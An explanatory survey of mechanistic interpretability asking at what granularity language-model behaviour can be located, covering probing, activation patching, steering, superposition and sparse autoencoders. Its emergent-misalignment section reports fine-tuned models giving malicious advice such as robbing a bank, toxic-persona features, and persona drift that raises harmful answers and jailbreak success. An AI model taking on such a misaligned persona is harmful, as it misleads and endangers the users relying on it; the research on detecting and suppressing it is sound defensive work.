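# Directions, Features, Circuits or Regions: At What Granularity Can a Language Model's Behaviour Be Located?

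## What it means to locate a behaviour in a network

Mechanistic interpretability studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Engineers design the procedure that trains a language model, but nobody writes the rules the trained model follows. Its behaviour results from billions of numerical weights that are adjusted during training, so researchers work backwards from the trained network to an explanation. An early step is nearly always to locate the behaviour, which means identifying the part of the network that produces it. Researchers can then monitor or edit that part, or at least know where to look next.

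Researchers disagree about what a network's parts are. A network's architecture divides it into layers and smaller blocks, but what the network has learned need not follow those divisions. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) conclude that neurons, attention heads and layers all correspond poorly to a network's natural parts.

A claim about location is only one kind of claim about a model. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) borrows three levels of analysis from the neuroscientist David Marr and illustrates them with grammar. A claim about what a model computes would be that it completes sentences grammatically. A claim about its algorithm would be that it finds the subject, determines whether the subject is singular or plural, and then picks a matching verb. A claim about its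 implementation would be that certain neurons encode the subject's number. Debates about location concern this third level.

Subject-verb agreement is one of the field's standard test cases. After "The parents" a competent model should give "are" a higher probability than "is", and after "The parent" the reverse. The right answer is never in doubt, and changing one letter of the input flips it. A model cannot solve the task by tracking which words tend to follow which, because in "The keys to the cabinet" the noun nearest the verb is singular but the verb must be plural. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark for agreement from pairs of inputs that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural.

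### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, that is, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer has an attention block and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Neither block overwrites the vector at a position; each adds to it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the update at layer i as

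r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

where r is the running total at one token position, a is the output of the attention block, m is the output of the MLP, and r(0) is the token's initial vector. Researchers call the running total the residual stream.

Each block adds its output to the residual stream, so whatever layer 3 adds is still in the total at layer 20 unless a later block cancels it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes the stream as a shared communication channel through which any block's output can influence any later block. The parts behind one behaviour therefore need not be in adjacent layers.

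An attention block consists of several parallel attention heads. At each position, a head computes how much weight to give that position and each earlier one, then adds a weighted mixture of information from them to the stream. Heads are the only parts that move information from one token to another. The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a longer vector, applies a nonlinear function to every entry (roughly, large positive values pass and negative ones go to about zero), and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the stream's length. The entries of the longer vector after the nonlinearity are the MLP neurons. Many newer models also multiply each entry by a second value, which acts as a gate. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A fixed formula converts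 the logits into probabilities for the next token.

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) sets out the minimum a language model must do to make a verb agree with its subject. In "The keys to the cabinet", the plural first appears at "keys", but the model predicts the verb at "cabinet". The model therefore has to register the subject's number at "keys", carry it to "cabinet" through an attention head, and there raise the logit of "are" above that of "is". In the short prompt "The parents", the subject is the last word, so its number doesn't have to be carried to another position.

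### Finding information and showing that the model uses it

An activation is the vector that a network computes at one layer and one token position. The older way to study activations is probing. A researcher collects many activations, labels each one (for example, singular subject or plural subject) and trains a small classifier to predict the label. If the classifier succeeds on new sentences, the information can be extracted from the activations.

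A probe can extract a concept from a model's activations even if the model itself does not. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey organised around the choice of unit, point out that part of an activation can correlate with a concept without affecting the output, so probing yields many false positives. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a chatbot that refuses harmful requests. If the activations at some layer accurately predict refusal, a researcher can conclude only that refusal is decodable from that layer, because an earlier layer may encode another concept that drives both the activations and the refusal. They also note that practitioners often find a probe that scores well, but pushing the activations along the direction it found does not reliably change the behaviour.

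To show that a model uses a unit, the researcher has to intervene while the model runs. The bluntest intervention is ablation, which removes the unit's contribution to see how the model's behaviour changes. Setting the unit to zero is simple, but Mueller and colleagues note that it is hard to justify, since a neuron's default value may not be zero and the rest of the network has never received a zero from it. Many studies therefore use mean ablation, which sets the unit to its average over a set of inputs. Both methods remove everything the unit carries, including information irrelevant to the behaviour being studied. For example, ablating a neuron that detects the word "dog" may lower the probability of "is" in a sentence about a dog, but this reveals almost nothing about subject-verb agreement in general. Ablation can also understate a unit's importance, because other attention heads sometimes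 compensate when one is removed.

Activation patching is more precise. The researcher runs the model on "The keys", saves the activation of one unit, then runs the model on "The key" with the saved activation in place of the natural one. If the prediction swings from "is" towards "are", the unit carries grammatical number. The size of the swing in some chosen measure m is the unit's indirect effect:

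indirect effect = m(unit at its natural value) − m(unit at the value from the other prompt)

Patching is precise, but it finds only units whose activity differs between the two prompts, and someone has to write prompts that differ in exactly one respect. It is also slow because every unit needs its own run, so researchers often estimate all the effects at once from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a small change in each unit. Yao and colleagues use such estimates to generate hypotheses, then test the candidates by intervening on them directly.

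Steering changes an activation to shift behaviour in an intended way, for instance by adding a multiple of a chosen direction at every token. Success shows that the direction can change the behaviour, but not that the model relies on it without the intervention. Joshi and colleagues' argument implies that changing refusal on the tested prompts is not enough to identify *the* refusal mechanism.

### Scoring a proposed location

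All of these tests need a number for how well the model performs. For agreement the usual choice is the logit difference, the logit of the correct verb minus the logit of the incorrect one:

m = logit("are") − logit("is"), after "The parents"

The logit difference is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the correct and incorrect verb forms, so a positive value means that the model gives the correct form the higher probability. Yao and colleagues report an average of 3.48 for the fully trained pythia-1b, an open model with about a billion parameters, which means that the correct verb is typically about thirty times as probable as the wrong one.

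Now suppose a researcher proposes a circuit C, a small set of units and connections, as the place where agreement happens. Arora and colleagues, following earlier work, score it with two quantities. Write m(M) for the average logit difference of the whole model, m(∅) for its value when every unit under study is ablated, m(C) for its value when everything outside the circuit is ablated, and m(not C) for its value when only the circuit is ablated. Then

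faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

completeness = [m(not C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0 (despite the name, lower completeness is better). Subtracting m(∅) matters because a fully ablated model may still favour one verb form, and that preference should not count towards the circuit's score.

In an invented example, the whole model has a logit difference of 4.0, which falls to 0.5 with everything ablated. The circuit alone gives 3.3, and the model without the circuit gives 1.2. Faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8, so the circuit preserves four fifths of the behaviour. Completeness is (1.2 − 0.5) / 3.5 = 0.2, so one fifth of the behaviour survives without the circuit. The two scores need not add up to one. If the network had a second, redundant mechanism for agreement, the circuit could have a faithfulness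 near 1 even though ablating it barely reduced the behaviour, and only the completeness score would show this.

Yao and colleagues use a related pair of measures, because "everything outside the circuit" is hard to define when the candidate is a single head. Their necessity is the share of the logit difference that disappears when the candidate is ablated. In the invented example, ablation lowers the difference from 4.0 to 1.2, so necessity is (4.0 − 1.2) / 4.0 = 0.7. Their sufficiency is the change in logit difference from patching the candidate's activations, divided by the change from swapping the noun itself. If patching moves the difference from 4.0 to −2.0 and swapping the noun moves it from 4.0 to −4.0, sufficiency is 6 / 8 = 0.75.

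These scores mean little unless the circuit's size is also reported, because the complete model automatically gets a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Likewise, all information passes through a layer's output, so replacing that entire output with the one from another prompt has, as Mueller and colleagues observe, exactly the same effect as changing the prompt. Because this is true of every layer, the test can't be used to identify which layer matters.

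### The candidate units

The units in which a behaviour might be located differ enormously in size. The table lists them from fine to coarse, using Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model with 26 layers, as an example.

| Unit | What it is | How many in Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | a fixed vector in activation space; how far an activation extends along it measures the strength of a concept | unlimited |
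| Subspace | all combinations of several directions | unlimited |
| Sparse feature | one entry in a large learned dictionary of directions, few of which are active on any input | as many as the researcher chooses to train |
| Neuron | one entry of an MLP's long vector, after the nonlinearity | 239,616 |
| Attention head | one of eight in each attention block | 208 |
| MLP block | the whole MLP of one layer | 26 |
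| Layer | an attention block and an MLP block together | 26 |

Li and Subramani count 234 components in this model, made up of heads and MLP blocks. There are about a thousand neurons for every component. A researcher can test the components one at a time, and with patience all the neurons too, but cannot test every possible *group* of neurons. There is no list of directions to test. Finding one requires an additional trained tool, such as a probe or a sparse autoencoder (a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few sparse features), and the tool may pick up something that the model never uses.

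A circuit has no row of its own because it can consist of any of these units. Its size also depends on how its nodes are counted. Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes, so a circuit reported as 200 neurons can contain fewer than 200 distinct ones.

### Superposition, and why researchers left the neuron

Neurons seem a natural unit for locating behaviour because they are already part of the model, are easy to list, and the nonlinearity acts on each one separately. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) calls axes like these a privileged basis, because the architecture makes concepts more likely to line up with single neurons. The residual stream has no privileged basis. One could rotate it and undo the rotation in the surrounding weights, and the model would compute the same thing in different coordinates.

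Many neurons are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues proposed that this results from superposition, in which a network gives each concept its own direction and lets the directions overlap slightly. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n. The network can therefore store far more concepts than it has neurons, if most concepts are absent from most inputs.

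"Toy Models of Superposition" showed that very small networks can store more features than they have dimensions. One network had to store five features in two dimensions. When all the features were active most of the time, the trained network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon.

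Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart. If one feature is active with strength 1, a measurement along its neighbour's direction gives a false signal of about 0.31, the cosine of 72 degrees, even though the neighbour is absent. This is called interference. A threshold can remove it but also shrinks genuine signals. If both neighbours of an absent feature are active at once, the false signal doubles to 0.62 and may be mistaken for a genuine one, so the scheme works only if this rarely happens.

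How far superposition carries over from toy networks to large language models is less settled than the idea's popularity suggests. Elhage and colleagues themselves wrote that it was very unclear what to generalise from toy networks to real ones. A polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition either, because rotation alone can produce one, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. If two concepts lie at right angles in a space of two neurons and both are turned by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both concepts, but their directions still do not overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues therefore reserve the term "superposition" for directions that do overlap and whose values a decoder can still recover. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still list superposition among the field's core hypotheses.

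The idea nonetheless changed what people looked for. If concepts outnumber dimensions, neurons are the wrong unit. So are the axes produced by classical methods like principal component analysis, which cannot return more directions than the space has dimensions. Sharkey and colleagues describe how this limitation led researchers to look for methods that could return more, of which the sparse autoencoder became the best known. The move away from neurons may have been too hasty, since Arora and colleagues find that about two hundred neurons are enough for subject-verb agreement.

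### Two meanings of "region"

Some researchers think all these units are too small or the wrong shape, and refer to regions instead. They use "region" in one of two unrelated senses.

An *activation region* is a part of activation space, meaning a set of values that the vector at one layer can take. For example, a model's activations on legal text might form a cluster in which the directions that matter differ from those that matter on cookery text. A *network region* is a part of the network, such as several neighbouring layers or a set of weights scattered over many layers. Mueller and colleagues use this second sense when they suggest treating all the components with a large effect on agreement as the model's syntax region. One could then disable that region and see whether the model gets worse at answering questions. If the model does not get worse, it may be answering from surface cues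 without parsing the sentences.

Activation regions and network regions need not correspond at all. An activation region may lie within a single layer, and a network region may run through twenty layers without any cluster of activations that matches it.

### Choosing a mediator

Mueller and colleagues state the general problem most clearly. In the study of causation, a mediator is something through which a cause has its effect. Here the prompt is the cause, the model's output is the effect, and every unit in the table is a candidate mediator. Mueller and colleagues ask which *type* of mediator is the right one, and they set four criteria. It should be sparse, using as little of the network as possible; general, holding across a wide range of inputs; selective, explaining the behaviour in question and little else; and faithful to the original model. Faithfulness in this sense is broader than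 the faithfulness score, which is one way to measure it.

How much each criterion matters depends on the purpose. Explaining a behaviour also requires units that people can understand, though Mueller and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet measure understandability reliably. Understandable units matter less for testing an existing hypothesis, and are often unnecessary if the only aim is to edit the model. Mueller and colleagues generally expect finer units to do better on sparsity and selectivity, and coarser ones on generality and ease of search. Much of this is informed judgement, and researchers seldom measure selectivity in particular because they have tended to assume that a small, faithful circuit is also selective.

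Four points in this debate remain in dispute:

1. Whether a concept fits in one direction. If it occupies a larger subspace, or takes a different form in different activation regions, then removing a single direction leaves part of it behind.
2. What nonlinear components can represent that directions cannot. The strength of a concept along a direction is a weighted sum of the numbers in one activation. A network region that spans layers contains thresholds and products, and can compute functions that no such sum can express.
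3. Whether finer parts isolate a behaviour better. Li and Subramani test this through consistency (whether the same parts recur across examples of a task) and specificity (whether ablating them harms that task more than others).
4. What sparsity costs. A sparse substitute for a model's activations does not reproduce them exactly, and a shorter explanation is not always one that a person can follow.

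## The case for single directions

Researchers who locate behaviour in single directions hold that a model encodes many concepts, such as the truth of a statement or the language of a reply, as fixed vectors in activation space. They also argue that a direction is the part of a network that takes the least work to both read and change. In Qwen 3.5-2B, a small open model from Alibaba, a direction is a list of 2,048 numbers. Researchers can read it with one weighted sum and change it with one addition, without retraining the model or mapping the circuit behind it.

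### The linear representation hypothesis

This view assumes the linear representation hypothesis. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, states it as the claim that models encode high-level concepts as linear directions in activation space. Much of the evidence comes from probes. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) found linear representations of place and time, and Marks and Tegmark (2023) found a "truth direction" that lets a simple linear probe separate true from false statements on many topics.

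*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a sharper definition, which it takes from Park and colleagues. Let ℓ be the vector that the model computes for a context just before it predicts the next token, and let g(y) be a fixed vector for each token y in the vocabulary. Then

Pr(y | context) ∝ exp(ℓ · g(y))

A yes-or-no concept m has the direction v if adding a positive multiple of v makes the concept more probable in the output:

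Pr(m = 1 | ℓ + αv) > Pr(m = 1 | ℓ), for α > 0

For grammatical number, adding αv to ℓ changes the logit difference between "are" and "is" by α times v · (g(are) − g(is)). The same v works for number in general if the corresponding dot product is also positive for other plural and singular pairs, such as "were" and "was" or "have" and "has". Ideally, adding αv also leaves unrelated concepts, such as tense, unchanged.

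The architecture makes the last layer partly linear, because every logit is a dot product. The hypothesis is a stronger claim about the middle layers, and *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) splits that claim into two parts. Linear representation means that an activation is a sum of concept vectors, each multiplied by the concept's strength. Linear accessibility means that a weighted sum of the activation's entries recovers that strength. The vector that writes a concept can differ from the vector that best reads it, because when directions overlap, a good reading vector tilts away from its neighbours to avoid their interference. Even if both parts hold, the number of features a model can store grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

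*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) proves that, in a simplified setting where hidden concepts generate the text, learning to predict the next token leads to linear representations whatever the architecture. Roughly, if a concept changes the log-odds between two words by the same amount in every context, and the language model computes log-odds as dot products, then the concept must shift the model's vector for the context by the same amount each time.

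Stretching ℓ along some axis and shrinking every g(y) to compensate changes the angles between directions but not the model's predictions. Park and colleagues therefore proposed a different measure of angle, the causal inner product, which *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) describes as a way to find directions that allow meaningful interventions. Most experimenters still use ordinary angles. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

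### Finding, adding and removing a direction

The commonest way to find a direction is the difference of means. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, a benchmark for methods of this kind, define it as

w = (mean activation on texts with the concept) − (mean activation on texts without it)

Dividing w by its length gives a direction d of length 1. The strength of the concept in an activation h is then h · d. To steer, one adds a multiple of the direction:

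h′ = h + αd

To remove the concept, one projects the direction out. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, uses the form

h′ = h − [(h − μ) · d] d

where μ is the average activation. This gives every activation the same, average reading along d and leaves everything at right angles to d alone, so it is mean ablation applied to a direction. Omitting μ sets the reading to zero.

In an invented two-dimensional example, two texts with the concept have the activations (4, 5) and (6, 5), and two without it have (1, 2) and (3, 0). The means are (5, 5) and (2, 1), so their difference is w = (3, 4). Dividing w by its length, 5, gives d = (0.6, 0.8). The average reading is 7 with the concept and 2 without it.

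A new activation h = (3, 1) has a reading of 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6, so the concept is probably absent. Adding 5d gives (6, 5), with a reading of 7.6. Projecting the direction out instead uses the mean μ = (3.5, 3), which has a reading of 4.5. The reading of h is 1.9 lower, so the formula adds 1.9d to h and gives (4.14, 2.52), which also has a reading of 4.5.

### Emergent misalignment

The best-studied case for directions is emergent misalignment. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a smaller dataset, in this case some 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers on subjects unrelated to code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same result with wrong advice on health, law, personal finance and other subjects.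 After training on bad advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o was asked for quick ways to make money, and its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

Three studies looked for the cause with different methods. Soligo and colleagues (2025), whose work Wang and colleagues summarise, took a model that had become misaligned and subtracted its mean activation on aligned answers from its mean activation on misaligned ones. Adding this vector to the original model made it misaligned, and removing it from many differently trained misaligned models made them behave better. Directions extracted from models trained on different datasets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

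Turner and colleagues (2025), largely the same group of researchers, produced emergent misalignment with weight changes as small as a rank-one update to a single matrix. Such an update adds b(a · x) to the matrix's output, where x is the input and a and b are learned vectors. The change to the output therefore always lies along b, and only its size varies with the input.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, a separate team, ran the third study. They trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's middle-layer activations, recorded on pre-training text, which gave them 2.1 million candidate features. They ran the model on 44 prompts that tend to elicit misbehaviour, both before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 features whose average activation had risen most. Then they steered with each one, limiting the strength so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent, and chose the ten that controlled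 misalignment best. The strongest responds to quotations from morally dubious characters, and they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o produces misaligned answers. The rise in its activation separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one, and was visible even when only 5% of the training data was bad and the misalignment score was still zero.

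These results support each other because their methods have different weaknesses. A difference of means picks up anything that happens to differ between two sets of text. The rank-one experiments don't rely on such a comparison, and they show that a change along one output direction is enough to start the behaviour. The sparse autoencoder learned its features from pre-training text, so fine-tuning apparently strengthened a direction that the model already had.

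The three studies may not have found the same vector. OpenAI worked on GPT-4o and the other group on much smaller open models, and activations from different models have no coordinates in common. OpenAI also found ten features, which overlap but have different effects. Steering with the toxic persona increases illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm feature does cause factual errors. No single feature produced the same mix of bad behaviours as any fine-tuned model. According to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), subtracting the toxic persona almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal advice.

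Later work reproduces the basic finding. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered single features in four open-weight models. This raised misalignment to as much as 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned ones back to near their original rates. In *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour*, Arturi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning on different harmful datasets changes a model's weights in similar directions.

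The claim that one direction accounts for *all* emergent misalignment has less support. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared directions from datasets in different formats. In the open model Olmo 3.1 32B, the average cosine similarity was 0.77 between the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice, but −0.04 between those from bad medical advice and insecure code. Format explains part of the gap. In a Qwen model, the direction from bad medical advice had a similarity of only 0.46 to the direction from the same advice rewritten as code.

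They then tried removing misalignment directions from the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction cut this to 1.30%, but removing the direction taken from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. This result covers only one pair of datasets in one model, but it is hard to reconcile with a universal misalignment direction.

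Li and colleagues prefer an explanation based on distance. The closer a prompt's activation in the original model is to the average activation of the fine-tuning data, the worse the fine-tuned model behaves on that prompt, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 settings. Distance doesn't predict the effect of small changes in a prompt's wording, but a new direction they fitted for each model and dataset predicts it moderately well. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against a universal direction than against directions in general.

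*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also raises some doubt about how stable the behaviour is. It reports that a few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost at once, but that differences in response length explained most of the effect. It found only limited evidence for stable internal signatures of emergent misalignment.

### Character traits and the Assistant Axis

Chen and colleagues (2025) turned the difference of means into a general method for finding persona vectors, their name for directions that correspond to character traits. The method needs only a plain-language description of the trait (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). For "evil", the model answers questions under system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation) that call for either evil or kindness, and the persona vector is the difference between the mean activations under the two kinds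 of prompt. Subtracting the vector from the model's activations suppresses the trait, and measuring activations along it shows whether the trait is emerging during a conversation.

Chen and colleagues also found that narrow fine-tuning moves models along such vectors, and proposed that this explains emergent misalignment. Li and colleagues object that a model told to be evil behaves differently from one made evil by fine-tuning. With an evil system prompt, the average correlation between distance and bad behaviour was only −0.08.

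In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues asked where a chatbot's default character lies among the characters it could play. They had three open models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer the same 240 questions under five system prompts for each role. They averaged the activations for each role to get a role vector. The Assistant Axis is the mean activation of the model's default character minus the mean of the role vectors. It is similar to the direction along which the roles differ most, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of every model.

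A model's position on this axis helps predict harmful answers. In one Qwen model, the position after one turn had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers to the next question. Models stayed near the Assistant end when helping with code or writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and discussions about their own nature.

To stop the drift, Lu and colleagues use activation capping, which changes an activation only if its reading along the axis v falls below a floor τ:

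h′ = h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

In the two-dimensional example, with d in place of v and a floor of 4, capping would add 1.4d to the activation with a reading of 2.6 and leave one with a reading of 7 unchanged. Capping cut harmful responses to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) by nearly 60%, with no loss on four tests of ability. That is a strong practical result for a simple edit, though it took more than one vector. Each layer has its own axis, and capping worked best across 8 neighbouring layers in one model and 16 in another.

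The axis also doesn't show which character the model has moved to, only how far it has moved from its usual one. "Angel" and "demon" lie about equally far from the Assistant, yet the model gives more harmful answers as the demon. Other directions are needed to tell characters apart. Depending on the model, it takes between 4 and 19 dimensions to account for 70% of the variation among role vectors.

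### AxBench and how to choose the direction

*AxBench* tested directions from many methods in the same two ways. Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts from published labels of sparse features and had a language model write 144 training examples for each. In the detection test, a method has to tell whether a text contains the concept, and scores run from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect). In the steering test, another language model rates how well the steered answer includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads as fluent English. The steering score, from 0 to 2, is the harmonic mean of these three ratings, so one low rating pulls the whole score down. The table gives averages over two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

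| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction, trained to detect and steer at once) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | not tested | 0.615 |

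The difference of means beats SAE features at both detection and steering, and takes far less compute. But a baseline that only counts words scored 0.914 on detection, so most of these concepts are visible in the vocabulary and a high detection score is not very impressive. The linear probe detects concepts as well as any method but steers worse than SAE features, as one would expect if the best vector for detecting a concept differs from the best one for steering towards it. Prompting the model steers it better than any direction does.

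Defenders of SAEs replied that Wu and colleagues had picked the wrong features. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) kept only features that strongly raise the probability of the words associated with them. With their strictest filter, steering scores in Gemma 2 9B reached 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31, compared with 0.322 and 0.158 for the difference of means in *AxBench*. Their runs without the filter already scored 0.293 and 0.387, so not all of the gain comes from filtering. The comparison also favours SAEs because the filter drops concepts whose features fail it, while the *AxBench* averages cover all 500.

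In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) relabelled features by matching them to the tags users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Steering with features chosen this way worked about as well as LoRA, though still less well than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model.

Steering with one SAE feature adds one direction, just as steering with a difference of means does. The two sides disagree about how to find a good direction, but both assume that a direction is worth looking for.

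### Why control does not locate the whole concept

Steering vectors that work on average can have no effect on some inputs, or have the opposite of the intended effect. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) looked for the reason in the geometry of Llama 2 7B Chat's activations, using 36 datasets of two-option questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Two measurements on the training data predicted which behaviours could be steered reliably.

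Braun's first predictor is directional agreement, or how closely the training pairs' difference vectors point the same way. Each pair has one example with the behaviour and one without, and the steering vector is the average of the pairs' differences. Two differences of (3, 4) average to (3, 4). So do (10, 0) and (−4, 8), though their cosine similarities to the average are only 0.60 and 0.45. The steering vector alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the differences agree. Braun's other predictor is how well the two groups of activations separate along the steering vector. Braun argues that when both measures are poor, the model's representation of the behaviour is probably not linear, and no single added vector approximates it well.

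Srivastav's study of output language is a more favourable case, because a single direction gives nearly total control. For each layer of seven models, Srivastav found the direction that best separates sentences in two languages. In Qwen 3.5-2B, adding the English-to-Chinese direction at layer 18 turned 99.4% of the output's characters into Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random vector of the same length. Steering also made the model worse at answering a set of 200 science questions. Accuracy fell from 92.0% to 80.5% under moderate steering, and under strong steering the model wrote Chinese every time and never gave a valid answer.

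Removing the language direction gave different results. When the same model was writing Chinese, 89.0% of its characters were Chinese. Projecting out the direction at an early or middle layer barely changed that figure, but doing so at the final layer reduced it to 17.6%. Srivastav concludes that the direction is a useful part of a broader, possibly distributed representation of language.

The two findings are compatible, because a model may represent the language of a conversation along several directions, or rebuild it in later layers from the information that remains. The 99.4% in the steering test came from moving activations by five times the average distance between English and Chinese, which may have given them values that ordinary text never produces. Braun also derived steering vectors from seven types of prompt and found that they worked about equally well despite pointing in different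 directions, so the effective vector need not be unique.

Projecting out d perfectly can still leave information about the concept in the activations, as the four activations in the two-dimensional example show. After the projection, they differ only along the line perpendicular to d. On that line, the texts with the concept are at −0.2 and −1.8, and the texts without it are at 0.4 and −2.4. Both pairs average −1, so a new difference of means would be zero. But the texts with the concept are both 0.8 from −1, and the texts without it are both 1.4 from −1. Any component that can compute distance from −1, which requires a nonlinearity, can still distinguish the two pairs.

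## The case for sparse features

Researchers can compute a difference of means only for a concept they have already thought of. Advocates of sparse features see this as the main limit of working with single directions, because a language model uses many thousands of concepts, nobody can list them in advance, and the concept behind a surprising behaviour may be one nobody thought to test. They prefer to learn a large dictionary of directions from the model's activations, without labels, and then work out what each direction means. OpenAI's "toxic persona" feature illustrates the advantage, since few researchers studying insecure code would have thought to look for it.

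The approach relies on superposition. If every activation is a sum of a few directions from a very large set, then an algorithm that searches for sparse sums might recover the set. The usual algorithm is the sparse autoencoder.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list of numbers f, the sparse code. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write it as

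f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

where W_enc is a matrix, b_enc is a vector of offsets, and σ is a nonlinear function that sets most entries to zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from the code:

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space, and the matching entry of f is the amount of that direction to add. A sparse feature is one such entry together with its direction. Training adjusts both matrices and both offsets to minimise

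loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes codes that aren't sparse, with weight λ. In the original version, S(f) is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the entries of f. L0 is the number of nonzero entries, and researchers usually report its average over many tokens.

In an invented example, activations have two entries and the dictionary has three features, with directions (1, 0), (−0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder takes the dot product of an activation x with each direction, subtracts 0.2 and replaces negative results with zero. For x = (−1, 2), the dot products are −1, 2.2 and −1, so the code is (0, 2, 0) and L0 is 1. With no decoder offset, the reconstruction is 2 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (−1.2, 1.6). It differs from x by (0.2, 0.4), so the squared error is 0.2. If λ is 0.1, the L1 penalty is also 0.2, and the loss is 0.4.

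Real dictionaries are far larger. Leask and colleagues trained one with 49,152 features on GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 entries. About 42 of those features are active on a typical token.

The L1 penalty shrinks the activations of features that should be active, which makes the reconstruction worse. Later designs control sparsity in other ways. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest entries of the code and sets the rest to zero, a BatchTopK SAE does the same across a batch of tokens, and a JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each feature.

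### Early results and what followed

In 2023 Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs on a small language model and reported interpretable features that they could not find in its individual neurons. A year later Templeton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with as many as 34 million features. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) recount in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* that these included features for the Golden Gate Bridge, errors in code and sycophantic praise. Many responded to the same concept in several languages, and in images as well as text. When Templeton's team fixed a "transit infrastructure" feature at five times its maximum activation, Claude's advice on getting to a nearby grocery store changed from walking to walking across a bridge.

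OpenAI trained SAEs on GPT-4, and Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, an open collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. Google DeepMind's interpretability team once named scaling SAEs and studying their basic science as its two main goals, but in 2025 it made this work a lower priority. Anthropic still uses SAEs to audit its models.

### Dictionary size and feature splitting

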